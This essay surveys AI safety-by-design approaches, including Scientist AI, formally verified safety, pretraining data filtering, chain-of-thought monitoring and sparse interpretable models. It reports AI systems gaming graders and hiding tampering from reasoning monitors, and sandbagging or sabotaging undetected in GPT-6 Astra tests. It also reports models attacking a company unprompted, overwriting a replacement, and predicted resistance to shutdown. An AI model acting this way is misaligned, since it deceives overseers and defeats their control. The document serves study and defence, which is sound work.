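Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they can fail in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They found that Scientist AI was one of the two techniques least exposed to these failures, which they attributed to its lack of goals, since this leaves it no reason to pretend to be aligned. But they doubted that developers can keep goals out. Agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, "perhaps even almost inevitably", and a superintelligent chatbot with no tools might talk people into giving it some.

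Bengio and colleagues answer that goal-seeking develops only if something in training favours it, and that nothing in consequence-invariant training does. If a planner formed inside the network anyway, it would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of wrong estimates, which the theorem implies is unlikely. They admit that a network could hold beliefs that its statements never express. The reply is plausible, but it relies on *R* and *C* again, so it gives no further reason for confidence to someone who doubts the theorem's assumptions. Evidence from small trained models could provide such a reason.

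A more practical worry is that the first product, a guardrail, could stop nearly every harmful plan and still fail against an agent that keeps trying variants. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio answers that a single model could be both the agent and its guardrail, so neither would work against the other. That may help in the long run, but it would not help a guardrail for another company's agent.

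Dung and Mai consider the alignment tax Scientist AI's central weakness. They expect that for the foreseeable future it would be much less capable than conventionally trained models, so people would choose those even if Scientist AI were safe. Bengio told Wiblin that developers could keep the transformer, the training algorithm and most of the data, and would mainly change the objective and the format of the data. According to the formal paper, relabelling removes no information, so a good enough predictor could still reproduce an ordinary model's guesses about the next word. Bengio even expects better performance, because a model that has learned what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

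Wiblin found this hard to reconcile with the companies' lack of interest, since they would presumably be paying for the method if it produced more capable models. Bengio replied that they had not yet seen the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods. His reply explains why companies might overlook a good idea, but it doesn't show that this idea is good. Even if developers reused the transformer, they would have to pay for pretraining again, because the formal paper says that the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. Bengio accepts that a frontier-scale version would cost billions.

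Customers also want agents, whether or not tools turn into agents anyway. Bengio now proposes to build an agent from the predictor by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and stay safe. The published theorem does not cover such an agent. Bengio believes that the same kind of mathematics can, and LawZero is still working on the extension.

Critics also say that Scientist AI will arrive too late, since frontier models are improving quickly and already act as agents. Bengio's main reply is that the guardrail could be useful well before the rest is ready. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that one member of his team also hopes to build the method into the models of companies such as Cohere, so that LawZero wouldn't have to match them. Bengio also argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying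 several approaches, including ones that may fail. In CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls for companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems, and a halt would give LawZero time to catch up. These are good reasons to fund the work, but none of them makes it likely to be ready in time. The version that could be ready soonest, an adjusted open-weight model, lacks the guarantees.

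### Proof instead of prediction

Guaranteed safe AI starts from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper describes three components of the approach.

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
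- A safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or else a bound on the probability that it fails.

Suppose a learned controller decides each minute how much gas to let into a tank, and the pressure must stay below 10 bar. Engineers add a rule that overrides the controller. Whenever the gauge reads 9 bar or more, the inlet shuts and a vent opens until the next reading. Their world model makes three claims:

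1. With the inlet open, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar in a minute.
2. With the inlet shut and the vent open, it does not rise.
3. The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar.

The proof goes minute by minute. If the gauge reads below 9 bar, the true pressure is below 9.2, so it stays below 9.7 for the next minute. If the gauge reads 9 or more, the inlet shuts and the pressure does not rise. A tank that starts below 9.7 bar therefore always stays below it.

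This argument doesn't depend on the controller's weights. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, or even one with harmful goals, and the conclusion would still hold as long as the controller could act on the tank only through the inlet. The main appeal of the approach is that nobody has to find out what goals a learned system has.

The proof doesn't cover a gauge that sticks at 6 bar, because the third claim rules that out. It also doesn't cover a fire under the tank or an unknown reaction like the one in Hendershot's waste pipe, since either could raise the pressure with the inlet shut. And the specification covers only pressure, so the system would still meet it if the vent blew toxic gas into the street.

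Engineers can replace some of these certainties with probabilities. Suppose the inlet valve fails to shut at most once in 100,000 commands, and the rule shuts it 1,000 times a year. The chance of any such failure in a year is then at most 1,000/100,000, or 1%. But this figure still assumes that the model includes everything that matters. If the engineers think there is a 5% chance that they have left out something that could burst the tank that year, they can claim only that the total risk is at most 6%. To lower the 5%, they would need to know more about tanks, because better mathematics can reduce only the 1%.

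### How far proofs reach today

Formal verification already works for some software. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, showing that its code meets its specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of code. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that let a program steal secrets by measuring how long operations take. The seL4 proof was still correct, but it gave no protection against these attacks because it did not cover timing.

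This seems to be the usual way for verified systems to fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that came with proofs and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions about surrounding parts, such as the operating system and the network, or from faults in the specifications and the verification tools.

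Proofs about neural networks themselves are much harder. Also in 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a method for proving properties of neural networks, which they tested on experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units, and some of the proofs took hours or days. Frontier models have many billions of weights, and nobody can define mathematically what a correct answer to a medical question would be. So the near-term prospect is to prove properties of a gate around a learned system, as with the tank, or to have an AI system write ordinary code with a proof that the code is correct.

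The second option benefits from the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find and still easy to check, because a small program can go through it step by step. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they did not trust, and more capable AI would make the method easier to carry out. But this works only for the verifier. If an untrusted system also wrote the world model, no program could check that model against reality.

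### The British programme

The largest public attempt to develop the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research. The plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning group would train AI systems to produce these and to find controllers that came with proofs. Other teams would test the results in particular fields, such as balancing an electricity grid. Bengio joined as scientific director in 2024, and ARIA is among the funders thanked in the formal paper he co-wrote on Scientist AI.

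Late in 2025, ARIA seems to have dropped its plan for a large grant to a single machine-learning organisation and widened its work on mathematical tools. The change makes sense if general frontier models are learning to write code and proofs well enough that a specialised system would add little. It also makes the programme less of an alternative to those models. Tools for checking an untrusted AI system's work add a safeguard but don't make the system itself safe by design, although the software it produces may be.

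### Whether anyone can model the world, or harm

The main objection is that nobody can write an accurate enough model of the world, or of harm. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) makes the first half of this case. A proof about a physical system is only as good as the match between the system and the symbols in the proof. Engineers can get that match fairly close for a tank. For a human body, they would need a model that predicted the effect of any molecule on any patient, which would make clinical trials unnecessary. A system that talks to people is harder still to model, because its effects depend on what those people believe and do next.

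Harm is no easier to define. Dung and Mai note that a formal guarantee may define safety too narrowly and so permit some catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues face the same problem with their guardrail, which needs a description of the harm to avoid. They say that a definition that held up against a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They avoid the full difficulty because they can describe harm in ordinary language and let the predictor allow for several readings of it, and because training never pushes the predictor to exploit the description. Neither reason applies to a controller that optimises within a formal specification.

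Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be cautious without being accurate. The tank engineers know only that the pressure never rises faster than 0.5 bar a minute, and if they are unsure of that limit, they can assume 1 bar and shut the inlet sooner. Engineers can also include several theories in a model and require the proof to hold under all of them. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup if they diverge. People who rely on tests instead of proofs also make assumptions about the world, but they rarely write them down.

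This reply works well where engineers can choose a safe side to err on, such as lower pressure in a tank or less current in most machines. It works badly where every option has dangers, as in medicine, or where caution leaves too little room to do the job. With an assumed rise of 1 bar, the inlet has to shut when the gauge reads 8.8 bar instead of 9. With enough such allowances, the tank would be safe but too empty to be useful. The approach therefore suits power grids, chemical plants and software much better than a general assistant. Failures in those three areas could also do great damage.

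### What people would have to trust

With a proof like the one for the tank, people would have to trust only the checking program, the hardware, the three claims about the tank and the choice to control pressure. An engineer who has never seen the controller can read each claim and dispute it. But the proof covers only that tank, and it no longer holds if someone removes the rule that shuts the inlet.

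With Scientist AI, people would have to trust that software had labelled billions of records sensibly, that the network had come close to a posterior that nobody can calculate, and that *R* and *C* were small. They would also have to take the developers' word that no version had been chosen for its results. In return they would get a system that could answer almost any question. If the argument is right, someone who removed the guardrail would get more dangerous answers but still no hidden aims, so the system would also pass a test that the tank fails.

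The two approaches could be combined. A predictor could estimate the chance that each claim in a world model is false, giving a better-informed figure than the engineers' guess of 5%. It could also suggest hazards the engineers had missed. But the proof would then also depend on the predictor's honesty, and if the predictor and the world model were based on the same tank records, a hazard missing from those records would be missing from both.

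## Safer choices within present training methods

Scientist AI needs a new training objective, and guaranteed safe AI needs a mathematical model of whatever the system can affect. A developer who adopts neither and builds an ordinary frontier model still has to decide what text it learns from, whether people can follow its reasoning and how tangled its internal workings may become. Developers can steer toward safety by choosing the safer option in each of these decisions. Each safer choice has an alignment tax, meaning the performance, time or money lost by making it. Companies are presumably much more willing to accept a small tax than a large one.

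### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its refusals with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without the dangerous material would be harder to retrain for harmful use. Refusals are easy to remove, according to a 2023 explanation the paper quotes, because later training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly puts a thin "wrapper" around them, which more training can remove.

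Their test case was biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered the training data in two stages.

1. Software searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the rest and dropped the documents it rated as hazardous.

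The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored about 50%. The filtered models did much worse, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. That is as much text as two or three thousand books contain. A determined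 group could collect that much, but it would have to know which texts to look for.

Filtering held up well when the added safeguards were removed, but it failed when an attacker gave the model a document containing the filtered information, as a search tool or web browser might. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

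The alignment tax is probably higher than the 0.83% suggests. The researchers found no loss in *unrelated* abilities, but a filter that drops every document with two suspicious words also removes a lot of ordinary medical text. A hospital group looking for a drug against a parasite would be among the first to notice the loss. The second stage reduces this problem by cutting the share of documents removed in the final phase of training from 9.4% to 5.0%.

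The result also may not carry over to frontier models. A filter that caught 99% of 100,000 dangerous documents would still leave 1,000, and larger models tend to learn more from fewer examples. The test measured harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind, which is the responsible way to run such an experiment but means the score measures the risk only indirectly.

Filtering training data is suited to removing knowledge found in recognisable documents. It is much less effective against deception, because nearly every novel contains a lie and a model trained on no text about lying would be useless for most purposes.

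### Teaching good behaviour early

Developers can rewrite troubling text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes instructions for turning a harmful passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent has to keep the original ideas, rephrase the harmful parts and explain why they are sensitive, and every sentence has to be safe even out of context. A model trained on these conversations still learns that people write propaganda, but the propaganda comes with reasons not to copy it. Rewriting preserves more of both the useful and the dangerous information than filtering does.

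Text about AI may need special attention. Much of what people have written about advanced AI describes machines that deceive their makers or turn on them. A model that learns to predict this text in pretraining, and later learns that it is an AI, may come to behave like the machines described. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled study of it. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not erase them.

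The method looks easy to adopt, since a developer only has to write more documents and add them to the training data. The lower score is harder to interpret. A model trained on many stories about good AI systems may have better aims, or it may only have learned what a good AI system would answer. These two kinds of model would score alike on many tests but behave differently when they had something to gain. A score on this kind of test is not an error rate for ordinary work, but an error rate of even 9% would be far too high for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day. The experiment does show that the text a model is trained on before developers train it to behave well affects how it behaves afterwards, and developers had little evidence of that before.

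### Keeping the chain of thought readable

A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it must write something down. On a hard problem, it writes an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. These written steps, called the chain of thought, are then part of the calculation, and people or other programs can check them for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

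*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading models' chains of thought as a new and fragile opportunity. About 40 researchers wrote it, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Reading the chains of thought proved useful after several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, that it was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

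According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), developers could lose this view of the reasoning by changing what training rewards, or by changing the architecture so that the model reasons without writing.

Rewards could teach an agent to hide its tampering. Suppose a coding agent earns 6 points for honest work and 10 for tampering with the program that scores it. The developers add a grader that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 8 points whenever the agent writes that it is tampering. Tampering openly now earns 2 points, less than honest work, but tampering without mentioning it still earns 10. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the most, so the agent learns to do that. The developers would no longer see tampering mentioned in the chain of thought and might well conclude that the tampering had stopped.

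Developers therefore have to leave the chain of thought out of the grading, which means giving up a convenient way to correct the model. It is easy to include it by accident. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had been reading the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning for its recent models. The company published evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research, an outside safety group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

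The architectural route is more tempting because it saves money. In a looped transformer, a token goes through the same block of layers several times, and each pass feeds the next without producing any text. More of the model's reasoning therefore happens in internal numbers that people cannot read. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. If those figures held for frontier models, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning would need two to ten times as much computing power as a rival that did not.

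OpenAI used this design for part of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the joint paper, said the company cares deeply about monitoring, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the first reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do once OpenAI had made the method respectable.

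### What happened to Astra's reasoning

OpenAI tests how well a model can control its chain of thought by giving it instructions about its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". A model that cannot follow such an instruction probably cannot disguise its plans either. The results in March 2026 were reassuring, and OpenAI titled its account of them *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions 0.3% of the time when its chain of thought ran to 10,000 characters. An earlier model, told to avoid the term "XOR", used it, flagged the mistake, then used it four more times.

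Six months later, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports much lower rates for two earlier models at the same length, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, so the increase is very large. The March figure is not directly comparable because control is harder in longer chains.

Monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, also fell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only commands to its tools, with no written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides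 messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Most of these failures came from tests in which someone had told the model to hide. In other respects, OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment. But OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought. If they did so in this simulation, Astra could have received fewer flags because it wrote down less of what it was doing, not because it behaved better. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

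The chain of thought still had some use. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cyberattacks, its chain of thought often included the limits of its task before it went beyond them, so a monitor reading the reasoning could have caught this.

Looping may have contributed to the decline, but the published results do not separate its effect from other causes. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, avoiding looped transformers would keep reasoning readable only for a while. OpenAI now wants auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it also agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examine whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls would be detectable.

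### Building a model that people can understand

If people could follow the calculation inside a model, they would depend less on the text it produces. But in an ordinary transformer, which researchers call dense, each unit connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated tasks, so nobody can point to the part that does any one of them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most of the weights had to be zero. This leaves each unit with only a few connections, which limits how much it can mix different jobs. For each of several simple tasks, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest piece that could still do the task, which they call a circuit.

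For example, a model that writes code has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In a small enough circuit, a person can find the unit that detects the opening mark and the connection that carries this information to the end of the text.

Researchers compared sparse and dense models that were about equally good at predicting text. On average, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the researchers switched off only the few units in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so it needed those units.

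A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed two separate checks, a far larger share than in dense models. Since weights of zero need no explanation, a person could explain a large fraction of a sparse model.

The alignment tax is very high, since OpenAI's researchers estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. One reason is that present chips multiply full grids of numbers efficiently but gain little when most of the numbers are zero. If a dense frontier model cost $300 million to train, a sparse one would cost at least $30 billion at that rate. The sparse models that people can read have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a hundred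 times fewer than the models in the filtering experiment.

To use less computing power, Gao's team suggests training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Connections called bridges translate between the two, so that a calculation can start in one model, continue in the other and still predict text well. Researchers could then study a behaviour in the sparse model and use the bridges to look for it in the dense one. But the dense model may also do things that the more readable sparse model leaves out, possibly including the behaviour that people most need to find.

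Finding small circuits for small tasks is also still some way from explaining a model's aims. If planning a fraud involved 1.6 million connections in a dense model, a sixteenfold reduction would leave 100,000, too many for a person to read. Chemical engineers start with drawings of the whole plant, while sparse models provide something like a drawing of one valve, though that is still more than anyone has for a frontier model.

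### Decisions that are hard to reverse

In May 2026 more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. In the consensus they published in July, they argued that basic decisions about an agent's architecture become locked in at the design stage, and that the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially after release. They agreed more about the design stage than about any later one. They want designers to limit an agent's permissions to those its current task requires, give it a traceable identity that shows who authorised it, and provide records from which people can reconstruct what it did.

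These three measures concern the software around a model, and a company can tighten an agent's permissions after release, though its customers may complain. Pretraining data is much harder to change, because the developer has to retrain the model. The consensus names careful selection of this data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. It also notes that pretraining experiments are expensive and slow. Companies would lose little by sharing filters, since none of them benefits from weapons recipes in its data.

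The participants were less hopeful about the more ambitious work. They said that methods aiming at safety by design are currently neither common nor practical for frontier systems, and that it is unclear how much unique value studying a model's internal workings has. Both judgments are hard to dispute on the results so far, though a consensus that includes developers may well lean toward what they already do.

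### Whether this amounts to safety from the start

One view is that these are the only changes developers will adopt. A filter adds less than 1% to the computing bill, whereas Scientist AI would require a new round of pretraining that costs billions. Developers can also keep their agents, chips, software and most of their data, so lock-in is not an obstacle. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at several stages, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Rofer's account of nuclear power also supports this view, if she is right that the missed opportunity was a safer version of the reactor that was already dominant.

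Critics answer that the main hazard remains. A model with filtered data and readable reasoning is still a general agent that gets its aims from imitating people and from rewards, which Bengio considers the two sources of the problem. Monitoring can reveal a bad plan but does not prevent the model from forming one. In chemical engineers' terms, monitoring is an active, added safeguard.

This objection is strong against monitoring but weaker against filtering, which removes part of the hazard. For developers who release open weights, this is more useful than refusal training that someone can undo in an afternoon. But filtering does not help with misaligned aims. Alignment pretraining is the only one of these methods intended to change the aims themselves, and so far the evidence for it comes from small models.

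A cheap choice can become expensive, so the claim that developers will adopt only cheap changes may also be less encouraging than its supporters think. Keeping reasoning readable cost little when every leading model reasoned in text. Then looping offered large savings, and within 14 months of the joint paper, one of the companies behind the paper had partly adopted it. If only one company gave up those savings, it would have to charge more than its rivals or earn less. This is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the joint paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He added that the standard would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

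## Why engineers first make a system work and then make it safe

A company that gives up readable reasoning to save computing power is behaving much as engineers usually have. People who build a new kind of machine mostly try to get it working first, and they or their successors make it safe later. Even the TRIGA reactor, whose design began with a safety requirement, came fourteen years after the first nuclear reactor. Teller's group could calculate how its fuel would behave because other physicists had spent those years measuring neutrons in working reactors.

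Engineers may put off safety because they don't know the hazards yet, because their machine works too poorly to bear any extra burden, or because a rival is close behind. Sometimes a safer design is ready, and even cheaper, but their managers don't want to be the first to try it.

### Working out the theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, probably made the most sustained attempt to work out how to make AI safe before building it. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about AI smarter than people as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's own history, he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but when he looked into the question he decided he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe.

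In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky suggested that designers start by describing a perfect system, before they know what is impossible or what they will have to give up. His perfect AI would not need instructions for every situation, and it would do the right thing even if one of its programmers had been wrong about what that was. He also ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution would fail as the AI improved. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the leading AI textbook later summarised him as demanding that designers build in friendliness from the start.

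From 2013 MIRI concentrated on mathematics. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein listed six areas of research: realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, designs that tolerate errors, and value specification. Logical uncertainty concerns statements that a system could settle by calculation but has not had time to, such as whether a certain 500-digit number is prime. Vingean reflection concerns how a system could trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail. MIRI chose abstract questions because people knew little about how future AI systems would be designed.

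In 2017 the institute moved most of its effort to engineering. Its researchers hoped to build AI whose thinking would be transparent, without relying on gradient descent, the method of training neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights. They kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. They also thought it was moving too slowly to finish before somebody else built general AI. Soares could not tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed.

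MIRI then shifted its top priority to public communication and policy (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024), because its leaders had become more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier development than about anyone solving alignment in time. That June, it parted with the researchers working on its mathematical agenda, who continued independently. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) judged that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster.

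MIRI's failure is limited evidence that nobody can do the theory first, because MIRI is a small organisation. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, a small fraction of what a single frontier model costs today. A commenter on its change of strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them sharing the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein did without it. It is fair to point out how few people tried, but supporters of almost any failed programme could say the same.

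MIRI's researchers also had to guess what kind of machine their theory would apply to. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, objected that the systems Yudkowsky described in 2008 were hand-coded, and that his conclusions stayed the same when deep learning took over. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser that the danger never depended on the type of AI, and that alignment is even harder when nobody has written the system by hand. His reply defends MIRI's warnings better than its engineering, because a warning about machines that pursue goals can still apply when the method of building them changes, but a design usually can't. Sabien himself considered the engineering effort the right bet, though he said it had produced essentially nothing.

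### What people predicted before they could test it

Some hazards were nevertheless foreseeable. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, an AI system with goals would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources. It would do so even without ill will or instructions from a programmer. If the hospital group told an agent to find a drug for a parasite, avoiding shutdown would help the agent succeed, because it could not find the drug while switched off. Extra copies and computing power would also help, and all of these would be useful for nearly any other goal.

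The forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces a similar prediction, that such a system would have incentives to deceive its operators and resist changes to its behaviour. Bengio's example of a model that copied its code over its replacement resembles what both texts describe, and no system in 2008 could have done it.

Present models, however, learn from text that includes these predictions. Tice and colleagues found that invented stories about misaligned AI made models behave worse, so the warnings may have contributed slightly to the behaviour. The predictions also left out the details an engineer would most want, such as which training methods would produce the behaviour, at what level of ability, and how often. A designer could still have learned from them that a system without lasting goals, or without the means to copy itself, would avoid a known kind of problem.

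Chemical engineers have a more systematic way of finding hazards in advance. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* recounts how Ken Gee, a production manager at ICI in the 1960s, spent three days a week for four months examining every part of the design for a new phenol plant. The study found many hazards and operating problems that the company would not otherwise have foreseen, and it became the model for the hazard and operability studies that engineers now carry out routinely.

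Gee knew the chemistry and had a complete design to read. AI developers have those advantages only with the software around a model, which they could examine the same way before the model exists. They have little more than general predictions, like Omohundro's, about the model's own aims, so this reason for building first is strongest for the part of the system that worries people most.

### When a small loss of performance ends a design

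Making a system safer usually reduces its performance, a loss called the alignment tax. Whether developers can accept that loss depends on how much performance they have to spare. Suppose customers will buy an agent only if it completes at least half of the tasks they give it. If an early agent completes 52% and extra safety training lowers that by 5 percentage points, to 47%, nobody will buy it. A later agent that completes 90% can lose the same 5 points and still sell. Early aircraft had the same problem, since an engine that could barely lift the pilot could not also lift much safety equipment.

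Waiting until a technology works well therefore makes safety affordable, but by then the leading design may be locked in.

The tax can be easy to overlook. Developers tune models on people's ratings, partly to stop them giving harmful answers. Gwern (2024), in *June 2024 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO*, pointed to a paper showing that this tuning makes models' answers much less varied, and wondered how much that would hinder using them to search for solutions. If a model makes 20 independent attempts at a problem, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. If it writes nearly the same answer 20 times, the chance stays close to 10%. A test that uses only one answer per question would not reveal this difference.

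A safety measure can also make a system more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model tuned on human ratings to those of an untuned model more than 100 times its size. The tuning made the model easier to use as well as less harmful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. This is the best reply to the objection that safety is too great a burden for early systems. Developers can look for safety measures that customers would want anyway, such as those that prevent rude answers, which customers notice immediately. Some hazards have no such measure, because customers may never notice a problem like a hidden aim.

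### More computation against hand-built structure

Many proposals for safe AI give the system some structure that people chose and can understand. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that 70 years of AI research had shown this approach to perform worse in the long run, though he was not writing about safety. In the pattern he described, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. Eventually a simpler, more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

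Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with a program that used search and learned by playing against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the general methods, search and learning, and let the system discover the rest.

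If he is right, MIRI's plan to avoid gradient descent was a bet against the strongest trend in the field. The kind of handwritten world model that guaranteed safe AI needs looks vulnerable too. Cheaper computing would not make a design competitive if it needs ten times as much computing as its rivals. If the price halved every two years, the safer design would cost in six or seven years what its rivals cost today, but the rivals would have become cheaper at the same rate.

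The lesson is less damaging to safety than it first seems. Sutton was writing about what makes a system capable, and a safety structure does not have to do that. The rule that shuts the inlet on a gas tank can stay the same while the learned controller behind it gets better. Scientist AI changes what the network learns to predict, and would still improve with more data and computation. Sutton himself notes that modern computer vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Built-in structure can last if it is general and doesn't obstruct learning. His examples are also all tasks with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or recognising a word, and nobody has a comparable measure for safety.

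Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that as computing power grows, people need less understanding to build AI, because they can replace insight with trial and error. But they still need just as much understanding to make it safe. So the longer people put off safety research, the more groups will be able to build a system without knowing how to control it.

Yudkowsky expected the alignment tax to be small. He thought even a hurried project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly, so a rival that neglected safety would gain little. But he made an exception for a world where developers had enough computing power to produce AI by directed evolution, generating many programs and keeping those that did well. Safety would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and any project that "cheated" would finish first. He thought humanity might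 survive such a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. The exception seems closer to what happened, because in training by gradient descent, as in directed evolution, developers select for results without designing the mechanism.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

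Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and both know it. If the weaker team takes no precautions, it scores 0.5. To win, the stronger team must then keep its own safety below 0.1, the size of its lead, which means the chance of disaster is more than 90%.

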